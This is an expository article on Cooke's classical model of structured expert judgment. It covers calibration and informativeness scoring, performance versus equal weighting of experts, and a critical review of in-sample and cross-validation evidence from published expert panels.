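# Performance weighting versus equal weighting of experts: the out-of-sample evidence

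## How are experts' probability judgments scored and combined?

Several experts' probability judgments can be combined by equal weighting, which counts every expert the same, or by performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions with known answers. Risk analysts have argued over the choice for decades. It matters whenever a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level or the dose at which a new substance poisons people.

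Analysts turn to experts in such cases because "hard data" are scarce for many of the uncertainties that matter in risk analysis (Clemen and Winkler, 1999, *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*). Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, rule out expert judgment on the speed of light in a vacuum, because physicists have measured it, and on the inclinations of a god, because no one has the relevant expertise. The toxicity of a substance in humans is a suitable subject, because it could be measured in principle, though not in practice, and measurements on other species bear on the answer. Where such related measurements exist, analysts can also test the experts on questions whose answers can be looked up.

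### Seed items, target questions and percentiles

A panel therefore answers two kinds of questions. Target questions are the ones the analyst convened the panel to answer, and their true values usually are not known in time to help. Seed items, often called calibration variables, are questions from the same field whose true values are unknown to the experts but known, or soon to be known, to the analyst. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes a study of the North American Great Lakes in which nine experts assessed thirteen seed items, including the pounds of fish landed commercially in 2006 and the number of days anglers spent on the lakes that year. Two US government agencies released those figures only after the interviews. The forty-one target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for the unobservable values they would have had in 2006 and 2025 if ships had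 never carried foreign species into the lakes.

Good seed items are hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer items that ask for predictions over items that ask for past values the experts have not seen, and items from the panel's own subject over items from a neighbouring one. If the target question is the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, their example of the best kind of seed item asks for the percentage that the World Health Organization will publish in a month's time. Past values from a neighbouring subject are their last resort. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer them no better than other people do, and that success on them does not predict success in the expert's own field.

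For each seed or target question, the expert usually states three numbers: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an equal chance that it is above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th. The interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile is therefore the expert's 90% range.

Each expert gives only three percentiles, so the analyst fills in the rest of the probability distribution while assuming as little as possible. The usual procedure spreads probability evenly within each of four intervals, with 5% between the bottom of a background range and the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% between the 95th percentile and the top of the range. To set the background range, the analyst takes the shortest interval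 that contains every expert's percentiles, along with the true value if the question is a seed item, and extends it at each end by a fixed fraction of its length, normally 10%. For a percentage, 0 to 100 is the natural choice.

### The linear pool

Decision makers often need a single distribution to feed into a model or a cost calculation. The panel can talk until it reaches one, or the analyst can compute one from the separate answers. The simplest computation is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

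F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives to the true value being x or less, and the weights wᵢ are zero or positive and sum to one. Equal weighting sets each weight to 1/n, which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes as the most straightforward method. If two experts give an outcome a 10% chance and a third gives it 40%, the equal pool gives it 20%. Averaging the experts' stated percentiles instead of their probabilities, called quantile averaging, generally produces a narrower distribution.

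Equal weighting needs no seed items, and analysts don't have to tell some experts that their opinions count for less than a colleague's. But it gives a badly overconfident expert the same influence as a careful one. Performance weighting keeps the linear pool and changes only the weights wᵢ, so the dispute is about how to set them.

### The classical model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment in its 1975 reactor safety study. Colson and Cooke recount that the study found large disagreements among experts and did not settle how to check or combine their judgments. In 1988 Roger Cooke, with Mendel and Thijs, proposed scoring experts against empirical data, and Cooke set out the full method in a 1991 book. He called it the classical model because its main score is a test from classical statistics, whereas others had proposed Bayesian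 methods. It is the leading method of performance weighting, and nearly all the evidence below concerns it.

The calculation starts from the four bins into which an expert's three percentiles divide the possible values. If the percentiles are right, true values should fall into these bins with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

With ten seed items one would expect half a true value in each outer bin and four and a half in each inner one. The analyst counts where the true values did fall and writes the observed shares as s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The relative entropy of s with respect to p measures the gap between the two:

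I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin contributes zero. The sum, I(s, p), is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right and the true values fall into the bins independently of one another, then 2N·I(s, p), where N is the number of seed items, follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom for large N. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the computed value. This is the chance that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

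The score drops steeply with each additional true value that falls outside an expert's range, as a simpler calculation using only the 90% range illustrates. With ten seed items, an expert whose probabilities are accurate should expect one true value to fall outside. Colson and Cooke calculate that, for such an expert, the probability is 0.07 that three or more fall outside, 0.01 that four or more do, and 0.002 that five or more do.

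The score also behaves oddly with the small numbers of seed items that panels use. Ten true values cannot be divided into shares of 5% and 45%, so the best attainable score with ten items is 0.83, and a score of 1 requires at least twenty. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical 90% ranges on all ten items and differ only in four medians, which one expert gets exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts in the lower of the two inner bins, this expert's counts become (1, 6, 2, 1) and the score falls to 0.39, while the expert who missed all four scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise ignoring differences between good scores and taking seriously only the difference between a score well below 0.05 and one above it. They also show that with ten items the test statistic is still some way from its chi-square limit.

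The standard calibration score also assumes that seed items are independent. But seed items often come from one report or region, so a single misjudgment can make an expert wrong on several at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that such positive dependence makes the score anti-conservative, meaning that it rejects statistically accurate experts more often than the nominal probabilities imply.

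Statistical accuracy alone would not be enough. An expert could get the frequencies right with ranges so wide that they are of no use to anyone. Informativeness, the other score, measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a flat one over the background range. Let rₖ be the fraction of the background range that bin k covers. For a single question the score is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

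and an expert's informativeness is the average of this over the seed items. True values enter only through the background range. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and halving the width to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.14. Width is not quite the whole story, however: Hanea and Nane point out that 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because nearly half the probability sits in the two points between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, since one colleague with an extreme answer stretches the background range and makes everyone else look better informed. Where answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts replace the flat background with one that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

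The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Within a panel, informativeness typically varies by a factor of less than 3, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). In the Great Lakes panel, statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to one or two billionths. Differences in the combined score therefore come mostly from statistical accuracy, and informativeness separates experts whose accuracy is similar. Cooke intended this so that experts could not make up for poor statistical accuracy by stating very narrow ranges.

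### The cutoff, and three kinds of weight

An expert's weight is proportional to the combined score, unless statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff α, in which case the weight is zero. The theory requires this cutoff. Cooke wanted a strictly proper scoring rule, under which experts maximise their expected weight over many questions only by stating what they believe, and proved that the product of the two scores has this property in the long run if it includes a cutoff.

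A more direct approach is to search for the weights that give the pool the best combined score. Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data and found that the resulting weights did not generally reflect how well the individual experts had performed. They rejected the approach because the experts' weights would look haphazard and because experts might skew their answers to influence the result.

The scoring theory does not fix the cutoff α, so the analyst chooses it through a limited optimisation, trying each expert's statistical accuracy as the cutoff. The lowest value keeps the whole panel, and the highest leaves only the most accurate expert, or several if they tie. Each cutoff yields a pool with its own percentiles on the seed items, so the analyst can score the pool like an expert. The analyst then uses the cutoff whose pool has the highest combined score. A panel of nine gives at most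 nine pools to compare, a far smaller search than one over all possible weights.

Cooke writes that this procedure typically pushes the cutoff so high that only one or two experts keep any weight. This is hard to explain to the other experts, and Hanea and Nane admit that it makes analysts nervous. The developers argue that a zero weight does not mean an expert was useless, because the remaining experts may already supply the same knowledge and everyone's percentiles still help to set the background range. In an ice-sheet study that Hanea and Nane describe, removing a zero-weight expert from the panel altogether lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. Such an expert can therefore affect the calculation, but the expert's own distributions for the target questions still contribute nothing to the pool. Analysts who dislike the outcome can instead fix the cutoff at a conventional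 level such as 0.05 or 0.01.

Published comparisons use three versions of the weights. Global weights use an expert's average informativeness over all seed items, so the expert has the same weight on every question. Item-specific weights use the informativeness of the expert's answer to each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question loses weight on that question only. This works only if experts recognise when they know little about a question. Both versions optimise the cutoff, α. Non-optimised weights have no cutoff. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) defines them by setting α to zero, so every expert keeps a weight proportional to the combined score.

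### A worked example

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, have each answered ten seed items. The true values fell into the four bins as (0, 5, 5, 0) for A, (3, 3, 3, 1) for B and (4, 1, 1, 4) for C. A's ranges contained all ten true values. B tends to guess too high, since three true values lay below B's 5th percentile. C is badly overconfident, since eight true values lay outside C's ranges when only one should have.

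Expert A's observed shares are (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), so the relative entropy is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 2.11, and a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.11 with probability 0.55. The same steps give the other rows. The informativeness values are assumptions, chosen so that the least accurate expert is also the most confident.

| Expert | True values per bin | 2N·I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Combined score | Weight |
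|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 7.27 | 0.064 | 1.5 | 0.096 | 0.15 |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

C is twice as informative as A but gets almost no weight, even without a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.05 would reduce C's weight to exactly zero and leave the other two weights unchanged. B's weight is less stable than it looks in the table. If one of B's three low values had landed just above the 5th percentile, B's statistical accuracy would have been 0.31 instead of 0.064.

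The experts now answer a target question about a percentage, with a background range from 0 to 100. Their percentiles below have informativeness close to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, in line with the table above. The last two rows give the percentiles of the average of the three distributions, first with weights of one third each and then with weights of 0.85, 0.15 and 0.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
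|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| Expert B | 50 | 57 | 64 |
| Expert C | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| Equal pool | 22 | 57 | 83 |
| Performance-weighted pool | 20 | 34 | 63 |

The medians of the two pools differ by 23 points, and the 90% range shrinks from about 62 points to 42. B's weight is only 15%, but it raises the upper end of the performance-weighted pool from 44 to 63. If the optimised cutoff were above 0.064, B would drop out too, and the pool would be A's answer. Whether that would happen can't be determined from the bin counts alone. The analyst would have to pool A and B on all ten seed items, score the result, and compare it with A's score.

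The real Great Lakes panel gives a similar result. Optimisation gave two of the nine experts weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other seven zero. The first expert had a statistical accuracy of 0.45 and the second 0.10. Weighting by accuracy alone would have split the weight about 0.82 to 0.18, but the second expert was more than twice as informative on the seed items and so received a larger share. On those items, the equal pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.044 and the performance-weighted pool 0.928. No such measurement exists for the target questions, but Colson and Cooke report that the two pools gave similar medians on them and that the equal pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

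### The in-sample record

This kind of comparison is in-sample because it scores the pools on the same seed items that set the weights. Many such comparisons exist because users of the classical model have kept unusually good records. Cooke and Goossens assembled the Delft database from 45 panels, with 521 experts and some 67,000 judgments on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to option trading. Researchers at Delft ran or collaborated in most of these panels, always under contract to a client with a problem to solve. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015.

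In 27 of the original 45 panels, the performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score than both the equal-weighted pool and the best single expert. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the performance-weighted pool was identical to that expert. The best expert outscored both pools in 2 panels, and equal weighting scored highest in 1, on ammonia. With global weights, performance weighting outscored equal weighting in 32 of the 33 later studies. The exception was a four-person panel on child health insurance in Nebraska, where the performance-weighted pool was twice as informative as the equal-weighted pool but had a statistical accuracy of 0.03 against 0.37. With item-specific weights, performance weighting scored higher in 31 of the 33, because equal weighting also scored narrowly higher in a panel on chronic wasting disease in deer. The ratio of the performance-weighted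 score to the equal-weighted score had a geometric mean of 3.36 with global weights and 3.86 with item-specific weights.

Performance weighting leads equal weighting most consistently in informativeness. In a later collection of 58 studies, Cooke counted 56 in which the performance-weighted pool was more informative than the equal pool, 53 in which its combined score was higher, and 45 in which it was statistically more accurate. Hanea and Nane, who treat small differences in statistical accuracy as meaningless, found performance weighting clearly more accurate in 51% of 63 studies, equal weighting clearly more accurate in 8%, and no meaningful difference in the other 41%. These figures suggest that performance weighting usually gives narrower ranges without losing accuracy, at least on the seed items.

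That qualification is serious because the comparison tests the pool on the same seed items used to build it. The experts' scores on those items determine their weights, and the analyst picks the cutoff that makes the pool do best on them. Cooke and Goossens themselves say that forecasting techniques always do better on the data used to set them up than on fresh data. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), which comes from outside the Delft circle, objects that the comparison scores the pools by the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness, the same formula that generates the weights, and that this may bias the comparison.

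The objection has limits, because the cutoff search does not include equal weighting among its candidate pools. The pool it selects can therefore score worse than equal weighting, as happened in Nebraska. Colson and Cooke stress that in-sample success was not guaranteed, since non-optimised weights gave lower statistical accuracy than equal weights in 30% of their studies. But the same figure can support the critics, because the optimised weights did better, and one would expect optimising on the test data to inflate a method's score. In-sample success is only weak evidence for performance weighting, although failure would have been strong evidence against it.

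Cooke and Goossens state that no theorem makes performance weights superior to equal weights, and that it is easy to construct artificial cases in which performance weights do worse. The question is therefore empirical. The ideal evidence would be the true answers to the target questions, but these later became available for only 2 of the first 45 studies and none of the 33 that followed. Researchers can instead set the weights using some of the seed items and score the pooled judgments on the rest.

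## How can weights be tested on questions that did not set them?

Cross-validation divides the seed items into a training set, used to set the weights, and a test set, used to evaluate them. Equal weighting needs no training, so the equal pool gives the same answers however the analyst divides the items. The experts have already answered every seed item, so anyone with the data can run the comparison again. However, researchers disagree about how to divide the items, and the division affects the result.

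### Four ways to split the seed items

The simplest design leaves out one item at a time. With ten seed items, the analyst sets the weights on nine, uses the pool to predict the tenth, and repeats this for every item. The ten predictions come from ten different pools, any two of which share eight training items. Clemen (2008), the first to ask how the classical model performs out of sample, used this design in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. A single true value is almost no evidence about statistical accuracy, so Clemen scored each study's predictions together, as if one pool had made them all. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies.

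In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied by splitting the seed items into halves. One half sets the weights and the other scores the pool, and then the halves swap roles. This is closer to real use, because one pool predicts a whole set of new items. It needs many seed items, so Cooke used only the 13 usable studies that had at least 16. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons, but the two comparisons from each study are linked. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) points out that for a given score on all the items, a better score on one half implies a worse score on the other. An expert who gains weight from a lucky first half will therefore tend to do worse on the second, which pulls the success rate of performance weighting toward 50%.

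The result of a half-split also depends on which items land in which half. In 2011, Flandoli and colleagues reduced this dependence by drawing many random test sets, each containing 30% of the seed items or eight items, whichever was more. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) gives the number of random samples as 500.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani used every possible split in *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014). Each of ten items can go into either set, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 divisions, or 1,022 without the two that leave a set empty. Only 10 of these splits train on a single item, while 252 train on five. A plain average would mostly reflect the middle sizes, so Eggstaff and colleagues averaged the scores separately for each training size. But computing time doubles with every added item. Seventeen items have 131,070 splits, and Colson and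 Cooke report that a fast PC needs more than 24 hours to work through them.

### Is leaving one out unfair to performance weighting?

Cooke objects that leaving out one item at a time biases the test against performance weighting. In 2008 he tentatively offered this as a partial explanation of Clemen's result, but by 2017 Colson and Cooke were calling the bias inherent. Removing an item raises the weight of experts who assessed it badly and may lower the weight of those who assessed it well. The pool used to predict each removed item therefore leans toward the experts who were wrong about it.

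Cooke illustrates the point with a coin. Expert 1 gives heads a probability of 0.8 and expert 2 gives it 0.2. Each expert's weight is proportional to the likelihood of the observed tosses under that expert's probability. After n heads and n tails, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

(0.8ⁿ × 0.2ⁿ) / (0.2ⁿ × 0.8ⁿ) = 1

so each expert has a weight of 1/2 and the pool gives heads 0.5. Now remove one tail. The ratio becomes 0.8/0.2 = 4, the weights become 4/5 and 1/5, and the pool gives heads

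4/5 × 0.8 + 1/5 × 0.2 = 0.68

That leaves a probability of only 0.32 for the tail that the pool has to predict. By symmetry, a removed head also gets 0.32. Over ten tosses, the performance-weighted pool has a likelihood of 0.32¹⁰ and the equal-weighted pool has 0.5¹⁰, a ratio of about 0.01. But the weights set on all ten tosses are equal, so the two pools would do equally well on new tosses.

The arithmetic is right, but the example relies on an exact tie. A fair coin gives five heads and five tails in only a quarter of all sequences of ten, and lopsided sequences make performance weighting look better than it is. With seven heads and three tails, leaving one out gives the performance-weighted pool 1.6 times the likelihood of the equal pool, although neither expert deserves more weight. The geometric mean of this ratio over all sequences is 0.24, exactly the same as when weights are set on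 nine tosses and tested on ten new ones. This follows from a general rule in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) that the expected cross-validation error equals the average error over random training sets of the reduced size. Leaving one out is therefore fair on average for a score that adds up item by item, as the logarithm of the likelihood does, except that the weights are set on one fewer item.

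The figure of 0.24 also reflects a real weakness in the weights. Nine tosses cannot split evenly between heads and tails, so one expert always gets at least four times the other's weight, even though both are equally wrong about a fair coin. A pool with these weights does worse than equal weighting on new tosses, and leave-one-out testing correctly detects this.

The classical model does not use likelihood weights, and Cooke presents the coin only as an analogy. The model's weights depend mainly on a p-value, and a single item changes an accurate expert's p-value less as items accumulate. Adding one true value below the 5th percentile lowers an expert's statistical accuracy from 0.83 to 0.40 if the bin counts were (1, 4, 4, 1), but only from 1 to 0.94 if they were (2, 18, 18, 2). The effect also depends on experts who err in opposite directions. In the worked example with experts A, B and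 C, the accurate expert A would stay far ahead of the overconfident expert C if any one item were removed.

When experts err in opposite directions, the problem also affects the classical model. In another of Cooke's examples, one expert gives 0, 4 and 8 as percentiles for all ten items, and another gives 2, 6 and 10. The true values are 0.5 three times, 4 twice, 6 twice and 9.5 three times. The equal pool's 90% range contains all ten. When the analyst removes one of the values at 0.5, which the second expert had missed, that expert's score rises, and the new pool's range no longer reaches down to 0.5. Removing a value at 9.5 raises the first expert's score in the same way, and the range no longer reaches up to 9.5. Six of the ten values therefore fall outside the range when they are removed.

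The reassuring average from the coin does not apply to Clemen's design, because statistical accuracy is not a sum of scores on individual items. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found a similar bias in machine learning when researchers score predictions from different training sets together, as Clemen did. On random data, where a fair evaluation should give 0.5, a common statistical model averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation. In a related test, the bias shrank as the test sets grew. Austin and colleagues did not study expert weights, but their result supports Cooke's objection to this way of scoring.

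Removing a single item can substantially change the weights from a real panel. Cooke reports a study of atmospheric dispersion with eight experts and 23 seed items, more than twice the usual number. One expert had a weight of 0.77 on the full set. Removing one item left that weight between 0.62 and 0.87 in 19 cases, lowered it to 0.50 or less in three, and raised it to 1 in one. Cooke treats such changes as a reason to distrust the test, but they are just as much a reason to distrust the weights, because the same panel with one question fewer could have given its experts quite different weights.

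### How many items should set the weights?

An analyst needs enough training items to tell good experts from bad ones and enough test items to tell good pools from bad ones. Cooke (2013) compares an expert whose percentiles are right with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the higher statistical accuracy on five seed items and a 14% chance on ten. Pools are harder to separate because they differ less. A researcher would need about 75 independent studies with five test items each to distinguish a perfectly accurate pool from one whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true values. Cooke writes that performance-weighted and equal-weight pools typically differ by no more than these two do.

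In 2013 he gave priority to the test set, advising that studies train on fewer than half of the items and keep at least eight, preferably nine, for the test. A study with ten items would therefore train on only one or two. Four years later Colson and Cooke recommended training on 80% of the items, mainly because experts' scores are very unstable on small training sets and stabilize once about 70% of the items are in training. Weights from 80% of the items also resemble the weights that the panel actually used. Training on 80% also takes less computing than training on 70%, since a study with 22 items has 7,315 splits at 80% and 170,544 at 70%.

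With ten seed items, this leaves two for the test. A two-item test can give only five values of statistical accuracy, from 0.94, when one true value falls in each inner bin, down to 0.007, when both fall in the same outer bin. Colson and Cooke accept that the test is weak but argue that the weakness affects both pools equally and so does not bias the ratio of their scores. That is doubtful when one pool has narrower ranges, because a short test reduces the penalty for overconfidence without reducing the reward for informativeness.

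The table below compares the average statistical accuracy of a perfectly accurate pool and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges again contain 60% of the true values. The figures for five and ten items come from Cooke's simulations, and those for two items come from direct calculation. The last column doubles the overconfident pool's figure because the combined score would double if that pool were twice as informative.

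| Items in test set | Accurate pool | Overconfident pool | Overconfident pool, twice as informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The overconfident pool scores above the accurate pool on two items but below it on five or ten. Milder overconfidence causes much less distortion. A pool whose ranges contain 80% of the true values scores about 15% below the accurate pool on two items and 18% below it on ten. The choice of 80% therefore matters most for panels that give nearly all the weight to one badly overconfident expert.

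The out-of-sample validity index summarises the result for one study. For every split with 80% of the seed items in training, of which a ten-item study has 45, the analyst computes the combined scores of both pools on the test set. The index is then

average combined score of performance weighting / average combined score of equal weighting

and a value above 1 favours performance weighting. To combine the indices of several studies, researchers take the geometric mean. Cooke shows why with a case in which performance weighting scores 4 against 1 in one comparison and 1 against 4 in another. The ratios are 4 and 0.25, and their ordinary average of 2.125 suggests a large advantage where none exists. Their geometric mean is 1.

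### Counting wins across studies

Colson and Cooke apply a sign test to the overall result, counting the studies in which the index exceeds 1. If the two schemes were equally good, each study would be like the toss of a fair coin. The index exceeded 1 in 26 of their 33 studies, and the probability of 26 or more heads in 33 tosses is about 0.0007, which they give as 0.001. The test needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it ignores how far the index is from 1 in each study.

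Results from different splits of one study are not independent, since any two training sets of eight items out of ten share at least six. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that this reuse of data makes the usual estimates of uncertainty too small. In one of their simulations, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The sign test assumes independent results, but it avoids this problem by counting each study only once.

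Studies can also depend on one another. Colson and Cooke left out a long-running programme at a volcano observatory and a World Health Organization project that spread 72 experts over 134 panels, because the same experts appeared repeatedly. The earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues is more exposed to this problem, since they cut the largest studies into parts that shared experts. Similar seed questions or the same analysts could link studies even when no expert sits on two panels. If the 33 results carried only as much information as 16 independent ones, of which 13 favoured performance weighting, the probability would be about 0.01 instead of 0.0007.

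### What a high index supports

A high index is evidence for a weighting procedure, but much weaker evidence for the weights a particular panel used. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other data sets from the same population, not the error of the model at hand. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) also treats cross-validation as a way to evaluate a training procedure. The tied coin is an extreme case because all ten tosses together give equal weights, and leaving one toss out never tests those weights.

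Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, accept this limit. Their example is a 2018 panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed items. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those items for training, and eight experts received weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The index for that panel therefore averages over many pools that only loosely resemble the one the panel used. Colson and Cooke suggest that a panel might choose equal weighting if performance weighting does better in-sample but worse out of sample. This variation weakens their suggestion, because it makes a single study's index a noisy guide to that choice. Their calculations also use global weights, whereas most panels use item-specific ones.

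Seed items are often related, so the test items are not entirely independent of the training items. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed items carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. One unexpected event can affect items in both the training set and the test set. An expert who happened to foresee it gains weight on the training items and then scores well on the test items, which makes performance weighting look better than it would on unrelated questions.

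Target questions may differ from seed items by more than the seed items differ from one another. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if the differences between experts come from circumstances specific to the seed items, the cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions. Both the training set and the test set consist of seed items, so no way of splitting them can show whether the results do extend.

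## What have the cross-validation studies found?

Five analyses have measured how often performance weighting beats equal weighting on seed items not used to set the weights. The share runs from 64% of comparisons in the earliest analysis to 86% in the latest. Performance weighting's advantage is much smaller than in-sample. In the recent panels, equal weighting has better statistical accuracy, so the advantage of performance weighting comes from its narrower ranges.

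Researchers with no stake in the classical model obtained the weakest results for performance weighting. They were Clemen, at Duke University, and Lin and Cheng, at Yuan Ze University in Taiwan. Lin and Cheng's *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009) followed up their 2008 paper by applying Clemen's leave-one-out design to more panels. The other teams had ties to the model. Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues, who proposed a rival scoring model in 2011, included Willy Aspinall, a frequent organiser of classical-model panels. Thomas Mazzuchi, a co-author of *The effect of the number of seed variables*, later published with Cooke, who wrote or co-wrote the remaining studies. The effect of independence is hard to separate from that of test design, because Clemen and Lin and Cheng left out one item at a time while everyone else used larger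 test sets.

| Year | Study | Data | Split | Measure | Result for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Clemen | 14 Delft panels | One item left out at a time | Combined score | Ahead in 9 panels |
| 2008 | Cooke | 13 Delft panels with 16 or more seed items | Two halves, each predicting the other | Combined score | Ahead in 20 of 26 halves |
| 2008 | Lin and Cheng | 28 Delft panels | One item left out at a time | Combined score | Significantly ahead |
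| 2009 | Lin and Cheng | 40 Delft panels | One item left out at a time | Combined score | No significant difference |
| 2011 | Flandoli and colleagues | 5 datasets | Random test sets of 30% or 8 items | Several, including statistical accuracy | Generally ahead in statistical accuracy |
| 2014 | Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 panels or parts of panels | Every possible split | Ratio of combined scores, averaged over training sizes | Ahead in 45 |
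| 2017 | Colson and Cooke | 33 panels from 2006 to 2015 | All splits with 80% in training | Out-of-sample validity index | Ahead in 26, mean ratio 1.44 |
| 2020 | Cooke and colleagues | The same 33 panels and 16 more | All splits with 80% in training | Out-of-sample validity index | Ahead in 42, mean ratio 1.63 |

### Clemen's test and Cooke's reply

Performance weighting won in nine of 14 panels, which is weak evidence either way. If the two schemes were equally good, it would win at least nine with probability 0.21. But even if performance weighting won in three-quarters of all panels, a sample of 14 would give a significant result only about half the time.

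Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but he objected to leaving out one item at a time and noted that Clemen had not said how he chose the 14 panels. Clemen had compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock-market gurus never beat. Cooke replied with the example of a winemaker who blends grapes well, and asked whether anyone would expect to improve the wine by mixing bottles.

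In Cooke's own test, which divided the seed items into halves, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 20 of 26 comparisons. He put the probability of 20 or more wins at 0.0012 if the schemes were equally good, and repeated the figure in 2013. The correct probability is 0.0047, as 0.0012 is the probability of 21 or more wins.

Even the corrected figure is too small, because the two halves of each panel are linked. Counting by panel avoids this problem. Performance weighting won both halves in nine panels, lost both in two, and won one half in each of the other two. Nine wins against two would occur by chance with probability 0.03. The result still favours performance weighting, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

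Cooke also gave two accounts of which weights he used. In the 2008 reply, he wrote that item-specific weights would have required new software, so performance weighting was tested without the option of choosing between item-specific and global weights. In 2013, he wrote that the exercise had used whichever of the two did better on the training half. The second procedure would make performance weighting slightly more flexible.

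The individual results vary widely. On one half of the seed items from a gas-pipeline panel, the performance-weighted pool scored nearly 1,000 times as high as the equal pool. On one half of the items from a European panel about wet deposition (the washing of radioactive material out of the air by rain), it scored about 1/350 as high. It was three times as informative as the equal pool on those items, but its statistical accuracy was 0.0001, compared with 0.11 for the equal pool. The geometric mean of all 26 ratios of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score is 2.65.

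In these early panels, the equal pool's statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in nine of the 26 halves, and below 0.01 in several of those. Performance weighting had the higher statistical accuracy in 13 halves and equal weighting in seven, with six ties. So performance weighting often did better on the older data because the equal pool was badly calibrated. Performance weighting does not have this advantage in the panels conducted after 2006.

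### Conflicting results and conflicting programs

Lin and Cheng used the leave-one-out design in two papers and got different results, so the design may not explain every poor result for performance weighting. With 28 panels, performance weighting did significantly better than equal weighting, though by less than in-sample. With 40 panels, they found no significant difference. In the second paper they also deleted questions that many experts had skipped and experts who had skipped many questions. The added panels, the deletions, or both must account for the change.

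Lin and Cheng concluded that earlier work might have slightly overrated the classical model, and that it was unclear whether the gain justified the effort of writing seed questions. They also found that both pools did significantly better than the single best expert, which supports combining experts but does not show how to weight them.

Cooke later compared the in-sample scores in Lin and Cheng's first paper with those in the Delft database and found large discrepancies. He could not identify six of the 28 panels because their names, numbers of experts and numbers of seed items differed so much. He lists both sets of scores for 21 panels. Lin and Cheng give the performance-weighted pool a score of 2.53 for a panel on sulphur trioxide, where the database has 0.55, and 0.000006 for a panel on space debris, where the database has 0.25.

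The equal pool's scores also differ, although equal weighting involves no optimisation. On a panel about building temperature, Lin and Cheng's score for the equal pool is less than one ten-millionth of the published one. The published values may be partly at fault. Cooke admits that some came from an old program that handled very small probabilities crudely, but he has no explanation for most of the differences.

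The database and Lin and Cheng's figures have the same in-sample winner in 19 of the 21 panels. In the other two, on space debris and movable flood barriers, performance weighting wins in the database and equal weighting wins in Lin and Cheng's figures. If their program made similar errors out of sample, their results may understate how well performance weighting does, but the in-sample figures don't show by how much.

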